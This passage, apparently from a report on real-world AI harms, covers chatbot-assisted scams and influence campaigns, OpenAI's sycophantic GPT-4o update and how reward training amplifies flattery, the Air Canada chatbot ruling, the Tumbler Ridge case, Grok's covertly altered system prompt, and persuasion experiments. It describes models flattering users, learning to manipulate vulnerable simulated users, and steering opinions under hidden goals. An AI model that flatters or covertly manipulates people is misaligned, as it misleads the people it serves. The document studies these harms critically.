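OpenAI's February report describes a closer parallel to the dating apps, a scam OpenAI calls "Date Bait". It very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers advertised an invented dating agency, Klub Romantis, on social media to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final and largest demand the "kill", and blocked him after it.

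OpenAI divides such scams into three stages: the *ping* attracts the target's attention, the *zing* stirs up an emotion, and the *sting* takes the money. A chatbot can help with all three, but the payment goes through a bank or digital wallet, where the chatbot's maker can't see it.

OpenAI writes that Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggests they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. The victim and revenue figures are at least compatible, since $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month would mean an average loss of $500. But OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scammers who report their results to a supervisor have a reason to exaggerate.

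The scammers kept records of their victims. One status report listed each man, the staff assigned to him and his "kill value", an estimate of what the scammers hoped to take at the end. Adding up these values would therefore not give the amount lost. OpenAI also reproduces a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from one victim and converts the sum to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of early 2026 it was about $1,200.

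The second scam, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover the lost money for an upfront fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and to make replies sound as if an American lawyer had written them. Here too, the estimate that individual victims lost thousands of dollars comes largely from the scammers. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about the scam, and FBI officials said it preyed especially on the elderly. The warnings are good evidence that the scam existed, but only OpenAI's records show what ChatGPT contributed.

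Neither company can say how much of this would have happened without AI. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason Date Bait attracted victims. The case that AI contributed a lot is stronger for the dating apps, where the software held most of the conversations by itself. Without it, the studio would have had to pay people to write as 4,700 characters.

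Users of the dating apps may also have been less likely to realize that they were victims. A man who sends a month's wages to a "mentor" and is then blocked knows something is wrong, and he may go to the police. A user who spent a few dollars a week on coins and then lost interest may still believe that his matches were real.

### Two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". In both, it was mainly the operators who conversed with a chatbot. Their targets read articles, listened to recordings or attended events.

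The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Local people worked for it, apparently in good faith, and wrote most of what it published. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce forged documents and scripts for fake recordings.

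One of those reports described a hoax in Peru. The operators impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

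During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators circulated a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. The government denied the claim, according to *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article in 24 Chasa based on reporting by NBC News.

The operators' reports are not reliable evidence of success. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed. The denial in Bolivia and the school event in Peru are stronger evidence because people other than the operators recorded them.

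The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters could find some of them because the articles, unlike private chats, were public. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in the *Middle East Monitor*, according to KJZZ. *The Washington Post* traced another article to a local American newspaper, the *Port St. Joe Star*, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. The publisher had not checked the author's identity because the article came through an organisation the paper had worked with for years.

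### How far a campaign spreads

OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first time it had rated an operation so high. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and grades an influence campaign by how far its material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 show how they apply the first five levels.

| Category | Typical evidence | Example |
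|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no sign of spread beyond the campaign's own circle | Batches of 50 tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
| 2 | Several platforms, little sign that real people passed the material on | About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles |
| 3 | Several platforms, with the material seen on a range of channels | Invented news videos on several channels about Bangladesh |
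| 4 | Established media carry the material | The Iranian campaign's articles |
| 5 | Politicians respond in public | The Russian campaign in Latin America |

Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated one Iranian campaign's articles at Category 4 but its social media comments at Category 2. The comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

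A practical advantage of the scale is that outsiders can often check whether a newspaper printed an article or a politician mentioned a story, whereas follower counts are easy to fake. The boundaries between categories still leave room for judgment. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts in Category 2 because it ran on several platforms without reaching real communities. It put a campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates in Category 3, also because it ran on several platforms, though Anthropic could not confirm that the campaign's most ambitious material had reached its audience.

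A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. An article in a small-town newspaper can count towards Category 4 even if it has only a few hundred readers. OpenAI (2025) describes an operation whose most popular video had 63,300 views, but there was no sign that its videos had spread any further. One of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the follower count does not measure how many of them opened an article.

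The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The Polish politician's reaction shows that the hoax reached him, at least indirectly, but he may have held the same view of Bandera's admirers for years. To find out whether the Iranian articles affected readers' views of the war, somebody would have had to survey comparable people who had and had not read them. Nobody appears to have done so, and experiments on persuasion can show only what such articles might do.

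The rating also applies to the whole campaign, not to the chatbot's share of it. Less than half of the Russian operators' work was fake material made with AI, and the hoax in Peru depended on somebody deceiving a school. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI mattered more to the Iranian operators. It helped them write English that real outlets would publish, which he thought they would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

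According to The Record, none of the campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, scored above 2. The rise to 5 is weak evidence that chatbots have made propaganda more effective, because the highest rating in each report depends on which operators OpenAI happened to catch, and the first Category 5 campaign relied heavily on methods that need no AI.

The scale is least useful for private conversations. Anthropic put the operation that impersonated the Iranian activist in Category 2 because its public material had spread mainly through the movement's own media and supporting accounts. The dozens of people the operators profiled hardly affect that rating, although they may have faced the greatest risk. In another case, OpenAI applied the scale only to "the public-facing part" of an operation and found too little evidence to judge its direct attempts to deceive individuals.

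## The GPT-4o update and other company decisions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company withdrew the update within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

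### Training, release and withdrawal

To update a model, OpenAI takes a base model that has learned to continue text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the weight of each signal.

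The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better memory, more use of feedback and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release mostly gave good results. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour showed no cause for concern. Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

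OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, though OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation in *The New York Times*. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The two accounts could both be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if managers knew about it, they accepted a known problem.

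OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and that choosing the results was "the wrong call". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new version every day. By then, the rate at which users came back had become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

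That earlier version, from late March, had a similar fault. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the one OpenAI had just restored, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### How approval can teach a model to agree

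OpenAI could have produced a sycophantic model without anyone there wanting one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a mild preference for sycophantic replies among the people who rate them into a strong tendency in the model. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed.

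Suppose a man is sure his new café will make a profit in its first month, but the figures he pasted into the chat show that it won't. The model can either agree with him or point out the mistake.

1. People compare the replies. Agreement is pleasant and the mistake is easy to miss, so they prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time.
2. Software learns a score, *r*, that predicts such choices. In the usual formula, the log-odds that one reply beats another equal the difference between their scores. Agreement therefore leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.
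3. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely without moving the model too far from where it started. In the ideal solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability × *e*^(*βr*), where *β* measures how hard the training pushes.
4. Every unit of *β* then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that used to agree 30 per cent of the time will agree 39 per cent of the time if *β* is 1, 59 per cent if it is 3, and 76 per cent if it is 5.

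The raters' preference stays at 60 per cent, and only the training pressure increases. A model that started out agreeing with the man only 1 per cent of the time would reach about 3 per cent at a *β* of 3. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that sycophancy grows when agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. Such differences in scores were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

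The same arithmetic shows how a new signal could weaken an old one. Suppose the main signal scores the correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.4 higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the correction scores 0.32 higher overall. If the main signal has only 40 per cent, agreement scores 0.04 higher. These numbers are invented, since neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

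A thumbs-up also records only what the user thinks at that moment. The café owner may approve of a reply in March and sign a ruinous lease in April, and his rating will still count in the reply's favour. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the update on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The problem may extend beyond ChatGPT, as Anthropic later found that users rated risky conversations with Claude higher than others.

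An A/B test that reports only average ratings could easily miss harm to a small group of vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, though, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT learned to pick out vulnerable people.

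Preference training probably isn't the main source of sycophancy in every model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After learning from example replies, but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences and finds that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training did amplify sycophancy.

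These studies are about where a model's sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain a sudden increase between two versions released about a month apart. OpenAI describes such updates as new training on top of an existing model, so the original training on text probably did not cause the increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. This is the best explanation available, but OpenAI has not published a test that removes one change at a time, and memory or the fresher data may have contributed.

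### Who was harmed, and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI's accounts do not identify anyone harmed by the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, but the reporters do not trace these crises to the update. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update was released, so it can't have contributed to his death, although an earlier version of GPT-4o may have.

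The A/B test could in principle provide some of the missing evidence. If OpenAI assigned users to the two versions at random, it could compare their later conversations for signs of delusion or crisis. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage. It was also small, and serious crises are rare, so it could detect only a very large effect. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 per cent for possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users in a week.

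In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and disagreed more with delusions. Some users felt they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers after they protested. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI faced commercial pressure, but not that the pressure made any later model more dangerous.

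OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Its announcement did not mention sycophancy, so the removal is not an admission that the model was harmful. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o, assuming 100 million people used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number of remaining GPT-4o users several times higher.

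GPT-4o remained available to some users after that date. Business and education customers could use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still build products on it.

### A refund from Air Canada

The Air Canada chatbot case is much smaller than the GPT-4o update, but it has a named victim and an exact loss, which the update lacks. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada did not allow this, as a page linked from the reply made clear. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

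In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to the page the chatbot had linked to, but Rivers wrote that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

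Rivers calculated that Moffatt should have paid C$979.48 and awarded the difference, C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The link between the reply and the loss is unusually clear. Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice, had phoned to ask how large the discount would be, and applied for it within a week, so Rivers did not have to reconstruct months of conversation or guess at Moffatt's state of mind.

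The decision does not show how many other customers received the same advice. It isn't certain that the case involved AI, as the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it may have been a simple program with prewritten answers.

The false advice was presumably an accident. The harm was also institutional, because the airline failed to check what its chatbot told customers and refused to pay after an employee had admitted in writing that the chatbot used "misleading words".

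### What Meta allowed its chatbots to write

Meta, by contrast, made a clear decision about what its chatbots could say, but no consequences of it are known. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Global News's account of the findings, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The document was about 200 pages long and was meant for the people who built and trained the chatbots, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. It described acceptable behavior, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

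Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. A spokesperson called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. Meta did so only after Reuters had asked about them, so it is doubtful that the company would soon have caught them by itself. PC Gamer pointed out that Meta did not comment on a rule that allowed demeaning statements about people's race.

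The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers documents like this among the best available guides to what to expect from such systems. But a rule does not show how often Meta's chatbots did what it allowed, whether any child received such messages, or what happened to a child who did. The chatbots may have behaved better or worse than the rules required. Meta's own statistics might not settle the question either, because reviewers who followed the document would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable and not counted it as a violation.

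### The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Automated software had detected Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025, and human reviewers had then considered whether to report it. They found no "credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had released her name. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its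 criteria and would now refer the first account to the police.

The people suing OpenAI dispute that the reviewers saw no credible threat. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes their claim that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. The plaintiffs name the department's head, Chris Lehane, as the likely decision-maker, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and denied that public relations had played any part.

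By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and that OpenAI had no duty to alert the police. Therapists in California can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, but OpenAI says neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

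The killings were deliberate, but they count as adversarial harm from a chatbot only if Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to prepare or carry them out. OpenAI says that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell in November 2025 from about 30 messages a day to about three. But some conversations involved advice on making explosives or other weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Nobody has yet shown publicly that this advice helped her in the attack.

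The claim that OpenAI should have warned the police does not depend on ChatGPT having helped the shooter. Even if ChatGPT had refused every request, OpenAI would still have read something alarming. On this claim alone, the shooting would hardly meet the AI Incident Database's test for an incident, because it might have happened in much the same way without ChatGPT. It would still be institutional harm if a referral to the police would have prevented it.

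British Columbia has sued OpenAI too, and also accuses it of designing an unsafe product, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. That claim is closer to the Raines' and concerns how ChatGPT replied to a troubled user who had identified herself as a minor. If ChatGPT's replies encouraged her, OpenAI's design decisions contributed to the attack more directly than the company's silence did.

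The harm could therefore be both adversarial and institutional. The evidence for the institutional part is stronger so far, because OpenAI admits it decided not to report the account to the police, and Altman has apologised for that decision. But the apology doesn't show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, or whether a report would have made a difference eight months later. To judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, a court would also need to know how many of the similar accounts OpenAI's reviewers saw belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

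### How company decisions become public

Incident reports seldom reveal such decisions, because a ChatGPT user can notice flattery but can't see how heavily a reward signal was weighted, what doubts a tester had or whether a reviewer recommended calling the police. Company employees can see these things, but they usually have good reasons to keep quiet. One of the AI Incident Database's reports on Tumbler Ridge is a copy of O'Leary's letter.

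Companies tend to review their decisions in public when they have little choice. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and had not planned to announce it. It published its explanation after users spent a weekend mocking the results. A change that slowly made a few thousand people more dependent on ChatGPT would not have caused such an outcry, and OpenAI might not have reviewed it.

Leaks depend on people willing to take a risk, and some of the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) says that the ban on Van Rootselaar's account became public through a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which OpenAI then confirmed. By then, OpenAI had already contacted the police about the account.

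Unlike reporters and incident databases, courts can demand documents and hold a refusal against the company. When Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers assumed it had none that would help its case and accepted Moffatt's figure. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI tried to keep the whole chat history under seal, citing privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on 3 December 2026, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons.

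The logs are due to become public on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. They should show what Van Rootselaar wrote and how ChatGPT answered, but not why OpenAI decided against calling the police. The reviewers' notes and internal messages from June 2025 are more likely to explain that decision, but the families may never see them if Corley dismisses the suits.

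## Grok's altered instructions and the question of mass persuasion

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. People asked Grok about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, and it replied with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours because Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X, whereas OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account did not become public for eight months.

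The phrase refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a genocide. The South African government strongly denies this. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has repeatedly accused the country's politicians of promoting such a genocide. That same week, the Trump administration had brought a small number of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

### What outsiders could check

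The replies are well documented. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler of *The New York Times* first described the pattern and that Gizmodo and CNBC independently confirmed it. NBC News counted more than 20 off-topic posts, according to The Daily Beast. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, ran her own test by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" She got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that a chatbot's answers normally vary but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

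Late on 15 May, xAI confirmed part of this, saying that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The steering was deliberate by xAI's own account. Outsiders can't check who made the change, why, or whether anyone senior knew. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company did not explain how an unauthorised person could have had such extensive access.

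The exact wording of the altered instructions is also uncertain. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok cited an instruction from xAI when Fortune asked it for an explanation. Grok also produced text that it presented as its temporary prompt. This is weak evidence, because a language model can make up a plausible account of its own instructions. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the episode, but heise found no sign of the political instruction in the published versions.

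A published prompt would not reveal every kind of steering. In February 2025, xAI had blamed another employee for a prompt that instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The Decoder reports that in April tests, Grok still did not name the two men as major sources of disinformation, though it had done so before. xAI said the prompt had not changed, but further training could have changed Grok's answers without any change to the prompt.

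The OECD incident monitor's entry on the May episode, *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025), describes a malfunction that "can mislead users" but identifies nobody who was misled. Someone who posts a picture of a dog and gets a reply about South African farms is more likely to be puzzled than persuaded. An instruction that affected only answers to questions about South Africa might have persuaded more people and would have been much harder to notice.

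### Musk's "fixes"

In the summer of 2025, after Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, in line with Musk's own position, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). This is better evidence of steering by an owner than the May episode, because Musk announced the change beforehand.

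By 8 July, xAI had also told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, as Fortune (2025) reports. Users noticed a shift to the right, and in one reply Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive that appeared to have encouraged this, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison noticed that the prompts xAI had published omitted one sentence that the company blamed for the antisemitic replies.

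To measure the effect of the changes, *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to a passage of the analysis quoted by FlowingData (2025).

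xAI has since made the slant a selling point. In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a spokesperson calls Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence".

A political slant in a model's answers doesn't by itself show that its owner ordered it. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models through their developer interfaces to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Convovo repeated 30 races without internet search. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, but Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three, as UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*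 reports. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to have come largely from what it searched for and which sites it found. But each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so they could not rule out an instruction from xAI.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

None of these tests shows how a steered chatbot affects its users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined this with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards with one-sided information. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them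 in a particular direction.

The researchers gave the chatbot the same kind of hidden goal in both conditions, so neither represents an ordinary chatbot with no agenda. In the steered condition, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other condition, which they call "non-explicit steering", they didn't mention those techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

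The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the middle. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
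| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. The odds were 300 to 300 with the chatbot and 315 to 231 with the cards, an odds ratio of 0.73 (95 per cent interval 0.58 to 0.93). Half of the people who used the chatbot still became much more convinced, so the result doesn't mean that it weakened people's beliefs. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its health safety guardrails may have made it less engaging.

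In conversations about public policy, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with a manipulative technique from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but the two versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. An owner who wanted to influence opinion might therefore only need to give the chatbot a goal, without telling it to manipulate, and the resulting conversations could look reasonable.

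Some participants also acted on their opinions. On policy, 34 per cent of those who saw cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the chatbot that had only a goal. But the researchers measured these effects in a single session and then told participants about the deception, so the study gives no evidence of lasting change. The results also differed between countries, most of all between India and the other two, so it is risky to apply a figure from one population to another.

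### How far opinions move, and for how long

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, a conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1.

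Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, which suggests that a developer's later training can matter more than model size. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

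Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models lost this advantage when the researchers limited them to short messages at human typing speed, which also reduced the number of checkable claims they made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and whether they felt a persuader had lied to them had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

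In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, a median of ten months after one short conversation. Among them the models' effect was small but still detectable, having fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

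A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so the strategies that changed more people's opinions did not reliably produce more signatures. In the 2026 trials, models also beat professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children, but about four and a half months later neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

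### From a paid experiment to a population

Nobody has shown that Grok's altered answers changed what the public believes. The argument that they could, or that another owner's chatbot could, combines the observed steering with these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that companies which build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. Unlike the Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI caught, an owner needs no fake journalists to reach people. The argument has four premises:

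1. People ask the chatbot about the subject.
2. The slant persists in its answers.
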